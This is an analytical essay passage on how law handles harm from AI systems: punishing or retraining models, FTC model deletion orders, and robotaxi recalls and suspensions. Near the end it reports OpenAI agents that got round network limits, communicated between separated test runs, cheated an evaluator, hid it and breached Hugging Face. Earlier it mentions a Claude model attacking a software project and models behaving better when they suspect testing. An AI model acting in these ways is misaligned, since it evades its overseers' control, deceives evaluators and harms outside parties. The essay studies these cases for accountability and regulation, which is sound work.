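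Evidence is mixed on whether training improves a language model's conduct beyond the cases it was trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of its conduct improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over further, and cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes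 poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A judge who sentenced Mythos 5 to retraining would have to define success carefully. If Anthropic trained the model on simulated attacks on software projects and then tested it on more of the same, it might pass without having improved anywhere else. The order would need to require separate audits of other kinds of conduct. Lemley and Casey add that an American court cannot simply order a defendant to obey the law. The order has to be specific, for example that a car must stop if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is above 0.2 per cent. They also want courts to allow time for testing, because code written in a hurry is often bad.

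Even if retraining corrects an AI system's behavior, that is a weak argument for punishing the system. When a prison sentence reforms people, it does so by giving them a reason or an opportunity to change. Retraining changes the system directly, as a wheelwright mends a cart, and a developer can do it the day after the harm without a trial.

Abbott and Sarch think punishing the system could still deter its developer. A company that loses a profitable model has a reason to build the next one more carefully. But the size of the loss would have little to do with the wrong, as was also true of the deodand. Suppose a model earns $10 million a month and a court has every copy destroyed. If a replacement is a month away, the developer loses about $10 million, and if it is a year away, about $120 million, for the same offence. Destroying the model would also harm customers who relied on it and had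 done nothing wrong. A court that wants to make the developer careful can instead fine it and choose the amount.

### Satisfaction for the victim

Mulligan bases the case for punishment on satisfaction rather than deterrence. Satisfaction here means restoring the victim's standing after someone has treated them as if they did not matter. If a driver hits a pedestrian and never thinks about it again, and a public fund pays for everything, the pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel that something is missing. Mulligan argues that if people get satisfaction from taking revenge on a robot, the law should let them have it.

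The psychological evidence supports Mulligan less than it first appears to. One study Mulligan cites found that revenge satisfied people when the offender understood the reason for it. Another found that punishing someone can make people dwell on the offence longer. A robot may be unable to show that it understands, so Mulligan wants a court or another public authority to recognise the wrong instead. But that recognition may be all the victim needs. Courts already award token sums to mark a wrong, such as the $1 that the singer Taylor Swift won in 2017 after a radio host groped her. A court could likewise declare that the maintainer of the software project was wronged, and say who should have prevented it, without doing anything to the model.

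Mulligan thinks noxal surrender might satisfy victims better than any other penalty. The victim could keep the robot or take it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. This makes some sense for a gardening robot, but handing over Mythos 5 would mean giving the maintainer a copy of its weights. Anthropic could keep its own copy and lose little, while the maintainer would own a tool for attacking software.

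Lemley and Casey compare punishing a robot just for the sake of punishment to kicking a puppy that cannot understand why it is in pain. They expect juries to want to punish robots anyway, and would sometimes take the decision away from them. Abbott and Sarch worry about giving in to mob justice, and cite the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that if a demand for blood is unjust, satisfying it through the courts is unjust too. If the program has no interests, punishing it could be unjust only to someone else, such as an owner who took every precaution. A conviction might also encourage people to think of AI systems as responsible members of society, which could lead users to trust them too much.

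### Cheaper ways to the same end

Abbott and Sarch test the alternatives on a made-up case. A program buys class materials for new Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university had taken reasonable care, so nobody would be convicted under existing criminal law.

Before a prosecutor could charge the program, the law would have to make it a legal person. The law could give it duties without rights, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow, as they did for American companies. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1933 against giving companies too many rights. The Supreme Court has since protected their political spending and, in one case, a company's religious beliefs. Courts would also need expert witnesses to explain how the program had reached its decisions. The court could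 then order the university to stop using the program, but the university would surely have switched it off already.

Abbott and Sarch would rather extend the law that applies to people. They suggest making it a crime to use AI maliciously or recklessly, and perhaps to fail to test or monitor it responsibly. These offences would not cover the Harvard case, where nobody was careless, so they also consider requiring anyone who builds or uses a risky system to register a *Responsible Person*, who would answer for its crimes. This is hard to reconcile with their objection that strict criminal liability for developers punishes the innocent. The best defence is that a Responsible Person accepts the duty in advance and knows what it involves, but the duty is still harsh on someone who carries it out properly.

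For most cases, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch prefer civil liability, which can compensate the families without condemning anyone. In 2019 they knew of no evidence that Hard AI Crime was common, but they accepted that the balance might change as AI systems did more. More frequent harm would strengthen the case for doing something, but not obviously for punishing the systems, because alternatives such as civil liability could also be used more often.

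Hu replies that punishing a robot need not excuse the people responsible. Its manufacturer, trainer and owner would remain liable for their own crimes, and a case against the robot might help to identify who was at fault. But an investigation can also do that without prosecuting the robot. The institute and Anthropic, for example, both investigated the Mythos 5 attack and published their findings within about three months.

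### When a newer model has taken over

Lemley and Casey discuss a *robot death penalty*, which means shutting a robot down permanently. They argue that if other robots run the same code, every copy would have to be shut down, and whatever the robot did well would be lost too. They would therefore reserve this penalty for robots that do serious harm nobody can prevent by less drastic means. This is more like destroying a dangerous dog than punishing it, since the decision depends on what the robot is likely to do next.

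By that standard, the case for destroying Mythos 5 gets weaker with each new model. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran the same scenario on them. If people stop using Mythos 5, deleting it prevents very little, and other models don't need its deletion as a deterrent. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may be good behaviour under observation. That is a reason to examine the newer models more closely, but not to punish the old one.

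Once the model that carried out an attack has gone, a court could try treating all the Claude models as a single offender, but it would then be punishing new models for an attack they did not carry out. The judge at Savigny declined to condemn the piglets along with the sow because there was no proof that they had taken part. A penalty on Anthropic can still have an effect after Mythos 5 has gone, because the company chose how to train that model and will choose how to train its successors.

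### The pig on the gallows

An essay in the European Review of Books argues that the pig, like a young child or a mentally ill offender, cannot sensibly be blamed. It describes the modern requirement of a guilty mind as a victory of reason over the urge to blame, and asks whether people must now restrain that urge when a robot causes harm.

| | The sow at Savigny | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
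| Could it say that the act was harmful? | No | Often, when someone asked |
| Where was the offender? | In the town's custody | In every copy of the weights |
| What would stop it doing the same again? | Killing it or penning it in | Deleting or securing every copy, or retraining that carried over |
| Who could learn from the penalty? | Owners and parents | Developers and users |

Hanging the sow or deleting an AI model can teach a lesson only to the people watching, since neither the sow nor the model learns from its own destruction. A court that convicted Mythos 5 could, like the court at Savigny, let a person at fault go unpunished if it treated the verdict as the end of the matter.

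Unlike an AI model, the sow could not represent a rule. The Bern council's point that an ox had received no law does not apply to a model that has read many laws and can explain them. Developers can state a rule to such a model before it acts, and investigators can question it afterwards, which no one could do with the dog that supposedly confessed at Leiden. A model could confess in words, but the confession would be weak evidence unless investigators could check it against a record of what the model had done.

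A fitting target for punishment must be able to follow a rule as well as state it. Most human offenders are able to obey the law, so it makes sense to threaten them with punishment and to reproach them when they disobey. The replays suggest that Mythos 5 could describe the harm, but that the description had little effect on its conduct. If audits showed that a later model's judgments about harm reliably governed its actions, that model would be more like a human offender than like the sow. Its developer would also have less need of a court, because telling the model the rule would usually be enough to make it comply.

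## Court and regulator orders to delete AI models

Regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models, usually because the company trained the model on data it had no right to use, and seldom because of anything the model did. A *model deletion order* makes the company destroy the model as well as the data, so that it cannot keep what it gained from the data. Lawyers also call this algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, a remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up profits.

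*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the idea of ordering companies to delete models to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep the algorithms that the data had improved. Rohit Chopra, one of the commissioners, objected that a fine would not reverse that gain. Two months later the FTC issued its first model deletion order.

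Deleting the training data but keeping the model can also leave people's personal information exposed. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 word-for-word passages of training data from OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model can also infer someone's health or religion, even if that person was never in the data.

### Four orders

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy | How it had to show compliance |
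|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | The data, and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it | A sworn statement |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and deleted accounts | Photos, face data, and any models built with the face data | Sworn statements |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Collecting children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and any models built with it | A sworn statement |
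| Rite Aid, 2024 | Careless use of face recognition on shoppers | The images, and any models built with them | A yearly certificate from the chief executive |

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica required the company to destroy the data and anything derived from it within ten days of the order taking effect. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared any of this material. But it was already defunct, as the security firm Sophos noted, and it never answered the complaint, so the order was useful mainly as a model for later ones.

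Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos of people who had asked to close their accounts, and 90 days to delete the models. Everalbum could keep a user's *face embedding*, a set of numbers describing a face, if the user agreed. The order made no such exception for the models, so Everalbum had to delete them even if every customer later consented.

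Kurbo was a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The order gave WW and Kurbo 90 days to destroy the models, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's newsletter. The Justice Department also announced a $1.5 million penalty. A commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the order covered, or whether there were any, so it is unclear how much the deletion cost the companies.

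Of the first three orders, one applied to a company that had already shut down, and another may not have destroyed any model. Everalbum is the clearest case of a working business losing something valuable, because it had also been selling its face recognition software to other companies.

Neither the Cambridge Analytica order nor the Everalbum order required an outside expert to confirm that the models had been deleted. The FTC could inspect records and, in Everalbum's case, interview staff who agreed to talk. Otherwise it relied on the threat of a perjury charge. Inspecting one computer cannot prove that no copy of a file exists on another, whereas a coroner's jury could examine a cart directly.

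The fourth order, against Rite Aid, instead concerned harm from using a model, which makes the case look more like a deodand. According to the FTC, the company's system falsely matched thousands of shoppers with suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020, and employees followed them, searched them or called the police.

The order required Rite Aid to delete only models built from the images it had collected, and to tell other companies to do the same. Rite Aid had bought the face recognition technology from two vendors. If a vendor had trained its model on other people's photographs, the model that misidentified the shoppers might not have to be deleted. Another part of the order protected shoppers by banning Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

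### Out of favour since 2025

Wilf-Townsend lists ten FTC orders of this kind up to January 2025. The agency did not use the remedy every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping recordings of children's voices to train its Alexa assistant, but it only barred Amazon from using deleted recordings in future training and did not make the company delete its existing models.

When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no company had challenged the FTC's power to order deletion and no court had ruled on it. The power probably comes from a statute that lets the agency seek injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this statute does not allow the FTC to recover money. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not bar deletion orders, because they involve no payment and prevent future use of the model. If so, "disgorgement" is an awkward name for deletion,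 since the word means giving up past profits, which the FTC cannot demand under this statute.

Politics has since limited the remedy more than the courts have. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a generative AI company, because the order burdened innovation. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures", but added that all options were still on the table. The FTC's settlement that day with the dating companies OkCupid and Match required no deletion, and neither did a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

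The FTC therefore no longer favours model deletion, but has not ruled it out. It remains interested in AI companies, and in October 2026 it issued the subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Its old orders also stay in force for a long time. The one against Cambridge Analytica runs until at least November 2039, though the company no longer exists.

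### Copyright suits and chatbot deaths

Private claimants have also asked courts to order the destruction of models. The US Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies and of the articles used to make them, such as printing plates. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and asked the court to destroy every GPT model that incorporates the newspaper's work. By February 2024, according to a count that Wilf-Townsend cites, four of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies explicitly asked for models to be destroyed.

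A model is comparable to a printing plate if it can reproduce whole articles, but much less so if it only learned from them how news stories are written. Even if a model can reproduce articles, the Act allows destruction but does not require it. A judge would normally consider whether money could make up for the harm, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what would be best for the public.

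In a major case in June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed copyright by acquiring and keeping pirated ones. According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, the remedy targeted the stored books and did not affect the model's weights. The FTC took roughly the same approach before 2019.

Deletion is less suited to lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots. These suits concern what a chatbot said to someone, and the company may have obtained all its training data lawfully. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to crime and violence. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* (September 2026) describes requests to stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party. Neither request would require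 OpenAI to destroy an existing model.

A bereaved family could use the FTC's reasoning if the company had unlawfully trained a model on their child's conversations. But deletion would then depend on a privacy violation that might have nothing to do with the death. If the family's concern is that the chatbot will harm someone else, they need to show that it is still dangerous and that nothing milder than deletion would make it safe.

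### One bad byte and the moving cart

| | Deodand | Model deletion order |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to it | A death | Usually a company's misuse of data |
| Must the owner have done wrong? | No | Yes |
| How much does the owner lose? | The part that moved, or everything that moved with it | The whole model, if any of the data went into it |
| What sets the cost? | The price of the thing | The value of the model, or the cost of replacing it |
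| Who receives the value? | The Crown, or whoever held its right | Nobody |
| Can the owner pay instead? | Often, in practice | Not under the FTC's orders |

The most serious complaint about the deodand is that it took property from innocent people. Deletion orders avoid this problem because a company loses a model only if it broke the law.

Deletion orders can still be disproportionate. The FTC's orders covered any model built "in whole or in part" with the data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. An order based on one unlawfully used blog post would also delete everything else the model had learned, much as the forfeiture of a moving cart included its load.

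The unlawfully used data may be a tiny part of what a large model was trained on. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The complete works of Shakespeare are about 1.2 million tokens, or nine millionths of one per cent of that total. If training on Shakespeare had been unlawful, an order to delete the model would still have covered all of GPT-4, including its ability to write code.

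Deleting a model can cost a careless company far more than a dishonest one. Suppose one company builds a face recognition model worth $2 million entirely from photographs it lied to obtain. Another builds a general model worth $100 million and overlooks some unlawful data that contributed 1 per cent of its value. Taking away the unlawful gain would cost the first company $2 million and the second $1 million. Deletion would also cost the first company $2 million, but it would cost the second up to $100 million.

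Defenders of the remedy see its severity as an advantage, because large technology companies have treated fines as a cost of doing business. Deletion also saves the regulator from putting a price on a loss of privacy. These are good reasons to delete a model like the first company's, where the model and the unlawful gain are nearly the same thing. They are weaker reasons to delete the second company's model, since a regulator could instead impose a heavy fine that bore some relation to the wrong.

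Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If it was most of the value, deletion is probably fair. If it was a small part, a court should also ask:

- whether the company knew that it was breaking the law
- how much harm the model would do if it survived
- whether a narrower order would be enough

American courts already do something similar when a builder puts up a wall a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. If the builder made an honest mistake and moving the wall would be very expensive, a court often lets it stand and awards the neighbour money.

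Narrower orders are less simple than deleting the model, and they have their own weaknesses. A company could filter certain answers, train the model further, or use *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove particular information without retraining the model from scratch. None of these works perfectly, and determined users may still extract what the company tried to remove. A court could instead charge the company a fee each time the model reproduces protected material, but it would have to decide how close a copy must be to count.

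In a private lawsuit, an order to delete a model need not lead to deletion. If a newspaper won an order to destroy a model worth $100 million, the company could pay the newspaper not to enforce it. That would bring back something like the Roman owner's choice between surrender and payment, except that the winner could demand almost any price below the model's value. This seems fair if the newspaper's work made the model valuable, but if the winner were a blogger who had lost $500, the payment would be closer to a ransom. The FTC could not properly make such a bargain, because it would be selling permission to profit from breaking the law.

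### Copies and descendants

A deletion order normally binds only the company in court and those acting with it. If a court ordered Meta to delete its Llama model, whose weights anyone can download, the order would not cover the millions of copies other people already have. Wilf-Townsend finds it hard to say how this should affect a court's decision to order deletion. Deleting Meta's copy would do little for the victim, but letting Meta keep it would reward the company for spreading the harm.

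It would also give other developers a reason to release their weights before a judge could rule. The judges at Bondy handled a similar problem better. When an owner hid his horse from them, they made him pay its value as well as a fine. A court could likewise charge a developer for a model it had put beyond the court's reach, and use the money to compensate the victims. Neither this charge nor deleting the original would stop the copies.

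Copies are easier to deal with when their holders are known. The Cambridge Analytica order required a list of recipients, which would let the FTC pursue them, and Rite Aid had to tell others to delete their copies. But a recipient might ignore an instruction from Rite Aid, which is weaker than a court order.

A company can train a second model on the first one's answers, so that the second is never trained on the original data. Whether an order to delete the first model also covers the second depends largely on the order's wording. Cambridge Analytica had to destroy any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, which probably covers a second model of this kind. Everalbum had to destroy models developed "using" its customers' face data, and a company in its position could argue that it had built the second model using only the first.

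A company can spend the 90 days before the deadline training a replacement if the order covers only the first generation of models. But extending the order to every later generation could force the company to delete its whole line of models over one batch of photographs, even those that gained almost nothing from them. The test of how much value came from the unlawful data would help here too, though the share becomes harder to measure with each generation.

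The same problem arises when a company adapts a general model. If the company used the unlawful data only for the adaptation, it can delete the adapted version and return to the original. If the original was trained on the data, every customer who adapted it has a model built on unlawful data, and most of them would have had no way to find out.

### Users and evidence

Suppose clinics use a model to check photographs of patients' eyes for damage from diabetes, and its developer obtained some of the training photographs without consent. Deleting the model would punish the developer, but it could also make patients wait longer for a diagnosis. Wilf-Townsend argues that courts should weigh the interests of people like these patients. A judge could also delay the order until the developer had trained a replacement without those photographs, and make the developer hand over its profits in the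 meantime.

Jeremy Straub argued in Lawfare in 2023 for making such algorithms and data available to the public instead of destroying them. His proposal resembles the official theory of the deodand, under which the proceeds went to charity. The wrongdoer would lose its advantage, but the algorithms and data would remain useful. This could work for a model trained in breach of a contract between companies, but it would be a terrible remedy for Everalbum's customers, whose complaint was that the company had kept and used pictures of their faces.

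Deletion can also destroy evidence. If a court had ordered Anthropic to delete every copy of Claude Mythos 5 the day after its attack on a software project, the UK AI Security Institute could not have replayed the scenario. Records of what the model did would have survived, but nobody could have tested what it would have done in different circumstances.

The FTC's orders partly allowed for this. Everalbum could keep material that it needed to preserve as evidence in pending litigation, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once it no longer had to preserve the material, it had 30 days to delete it and swear that it had done so. Cambridge Analytica's time limit for deleting material held by the British data protection regulator began only when the regulator returned it.

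An exception for pending litigation does not help someone who has not yet sued. A shopper who learned years later why a store had thrown her out might need the face recognition model as evidence of how often it made mistakes about people like her. A court could have an independent body keep one sealed copy for a fixed period and let investigators test it under supervision. The company would have to stop using the model at once, so it would not profit from the delay in deleting that copy.

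### Harm to the model

In its orders, the FTC treats a model as work product and considers only the interests of people and companies. Anthropic has also considered the possible interests of the models it retires. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Some of its reasons concern people, such as users attached to a particular model and researchers who want to study old ones. Another reason, which it called speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

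The promise covers models that Anthropic chooses to retire, and a company cannot use its own promise to avoid a court order. But if models might have interests, the promise does suggest a reason for caution, because deletion is permanent, while a company can bring back a stored model if people later conclude that deleting it would have been wrong.

That possibility is a weak reason to leave a model in service when it reveals people's private information, because putting the model in storage would stop the disclosures. It is a somewhat better reason to seal the weights instead of destroying them, especially if investigators want a copy anyway. But the sealed copy would still contain whatever the model had learned about the people whose data the company took, and those people would have to trust whoever held it.

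## Recalling, suspending and withdrawing AI systems

When an AI system behaves dangerously, the authorities can make the company repair it, or can keep it out of use until the company does, so they seldom need to destroy it. Most of their powers resemble those that product safety law provides for faulty brakes and toasters.

A *software repair* changes the program on every machine that runs it. A *suspension* takes away permission to operate, usually until the company meets a condition. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a *recall* returns a system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it, while a *withdrawal* keeps a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. Americans use "recall" more loosely, and a US recall of self-driving cars may involve only a software update.

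Recalls, suspensions and withdrawals all respond to a defect or a danger. An American car maker must recall cars with a safety defect even if its engineers took all reasonable care, just as a court can have a dog muzzled without blaming the dog. Guilt matters only if the company also breaks another rule, such as a duty to report what happened.

### One pedestrian and 950 cars

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM). The car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over. The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that it had failed to detect her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

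*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a defect in which the software could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but a later record of NHTSA's investigation quotes Cruise's explanation that the software could do this when a pedestrian was "positioned low on the ground in the path" of the car.

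California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver on 24 October because officials considered the cars a risk to public safety, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. It filed the recall, which covered 950 vehicles, on 7 November. By then it had sent new software to its supervised test cars, and NHTSA recorded that Cruise would repair every affected driverless car before returning it to service.

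Cruise got into more trouble over what it had told the authorities. The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the officials had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging themselves.

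In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which regulates driverless passenger services, and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal to avoid prosecution for submitting a false report. All three penalties were for withholding or misreporting information, not for injuring the woman.

The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the $10 billion or more that GM had spent on Cruise. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service. It cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason. But California had never restored Cruise's driverless permits, and without them Cruise could not run the driverless service there that its business depended on.

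### Waymo and the closed lanes

On 18 May 2026, seven robotaxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Because the cars ran the same program, all seven could easily make the same mistake on the same day, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

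The next day a company committee restricted freeway driving. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June, and by 29 June all 3,871 affected cars had new software. The update helped them recognise construction zones and made them slow down if they might be in one. Because Waymo owned every car, it had no other owners to notify, and nobody had to take a car to a garage.

The repair did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes. Within days, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Another Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway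 and drove briefly onto the shoulder. None of the closed-lane incidents that autumn caused a collision or an injury.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November. It called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, will keep the restriction until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The order covered only California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars.

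| Measure | Who decided | What changed across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise suspension, October 2023 | California's DMV | Cruise could not run cars without a driver in California |
| Cruise pause, October 2023 | Cruise | No driverless Cruise cars ran anywhere in the country |
| Cruise recall, November 2023 | Cruise | Supervised cars got new software, and driverless cars needed it before returning |
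| Waymo recall, June 2026 | Waymo | 3,871 cars got new software |
| Freeway restriction, November 2026 | California's DMV | Waymo cars had to stay off California's freeways but could use other roads |
| Waymo recall over closed lanes, November 2026 | Waymo | 4,488 cars stayed off freeways while Waymo worked on a lasting repair |
| Waymo recall over police hand signals, November 2026 | Waymo | Waymo had already repaired the software before it filed |

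Keeping cars off a type of road they handle badly can protect people while engineers look for the cause. Waymo took a similar approach after its cars had trouble with flooded roads earlier in 2026, tightening its limits on driving in bad weather and updating its maps. Every affected car had those changes by 20 April. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the lasting remedy.

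A narrow restriction also does less harm to the public than a complete ban. Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes at 95 per cent below that of human drivers. If that is even roughly right, taking all its cars off the road would have sent many passengers back to more dangerous cars. The freeway restriction dealt with the construction workers' problem and let the rest of the service continue.

Since July 2026, California law has let police officers issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, officers could not easily ticket a car with no driver. The company has to report the notice to the DMV, and a series of notices could give the DMV grounds to restrict its permit, though a notice isn't a fine. Because the process starts with an officer who saw what happened, the DMV depends less on what the company chooses to mention.

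### Powers in Europe and Britain

Under Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, the first duty to act falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring or for deciding who gets credit. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

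If the company does nothing, Article 79 lets a national authority evaluate a system that it has good reason to consider risky. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can give the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company still fails to act, the authority can ban or recall the system. Under Article 82, the authority can also require a company to deal with the danger from a system that complies with the Act.

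The high-risk duties, including those in Article 20, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. The delay does not cover the authorities' powers in Article 79, but until the duties apply, the authorities have fewer rules to enforce.

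The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious concern about a danger on a European scale, it can also ask the provider to reduce the risk. Before making a request, it can hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. It can fine a provider that refuses a request up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

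Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how each self-driving car drives. In the Act's wording, a car can commit a "traffic infraction", much as American judges called a ship the offender. But the sanctions apply to the company. The government can order it to change its conduct, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which may require the company to compensate people for loss or inconvenience.

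Under the same Act, a company that withholds safety information or gives false information can commit a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These provisions are clearly aimed at conduct like Cruise's. The government planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027.

### Agents that got out of a test

A regulator can keep a robotaxi off the road by refusing or suspending its permit. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, were running inside OpenAI's own testing programme, and the model mainly responsible was not on sale, so a regulator could not have withdrawn it from the market.

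Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round the limits on their network access. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. The fullest short account is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published in September 2026.

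*The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the agents used a previously unknown method of attack and that OpenAI's employees did not know what was happening for several days. Hugging Face reported the breach first. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had caused it (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

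Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping from their *sandbox*, a sealed-off computer environment for testing, and let the evaluation continue. This earlier warning called for a suspension, which only OpenAI could have ordered.

A recall by the European Commission would have been little use. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin notes that the Act may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed. The model also had no customers to recall it from. A regulator would have needed to know about the test and have the power to stop it.

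In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it initially treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had turned to *misaligned* strategies, ones that conflicted with what their developers wanted, to solve hard tasks. On 26 August it published a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which sets out further work on security, monitoring and alignment. The independent evaluator METR published its own investigation the same day.

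Perrigo reports that dozens of other companies, led by Nvidia, also responded by forming the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. These tools may help the next target, but they do nothing to stop an agent from leaving a test.

The UN panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, it gave more weight to the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents therefore did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. The brief reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but made no recommendations.

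Some critics thought this was too lenient on OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary corporate liability. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour could end up supplying the company's defence. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the FTC and several state attorneys general.

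The decision to continue the test in May supports the critics, because managers could have stopped it no matter how strangely the agents behaved. But replacing the managers would not have changed the agents' training. The Cruise case needed both a software repair and penalties for what the company had told investigators.

### Stopping a model before its release

Suppose a developer tests a new model a month before launch and finds that it deceives people more often than the last one and takes unauthorized actions. The developer can shelve the model without being ordered to.

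A model is easiest to stop before it goes on sale. Customers have not yet built anything on it, so clinics and shops lose no service, though the developer bears the cost of training a model it cannot sell. Once the model was on sale, the company would have to weigh the danger against the disruption to every user.

But a developer that chooses its own tests and standards can also lower them, and this voluntary safeguard is weakest when the company most needs money. Even if the developer withholds a model, a competitor might release a similar one.

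### One car or the whole fleet

If the woman in San Francisco had died and California still had deodands, a jury could have forfeited the car that dragged her. The defect would have remained in that car after its sale and in the other 949. The recall required a repair to all 950 cars. This is the biggest improvement on the old law, and it is possible because the cars run copies of one program.

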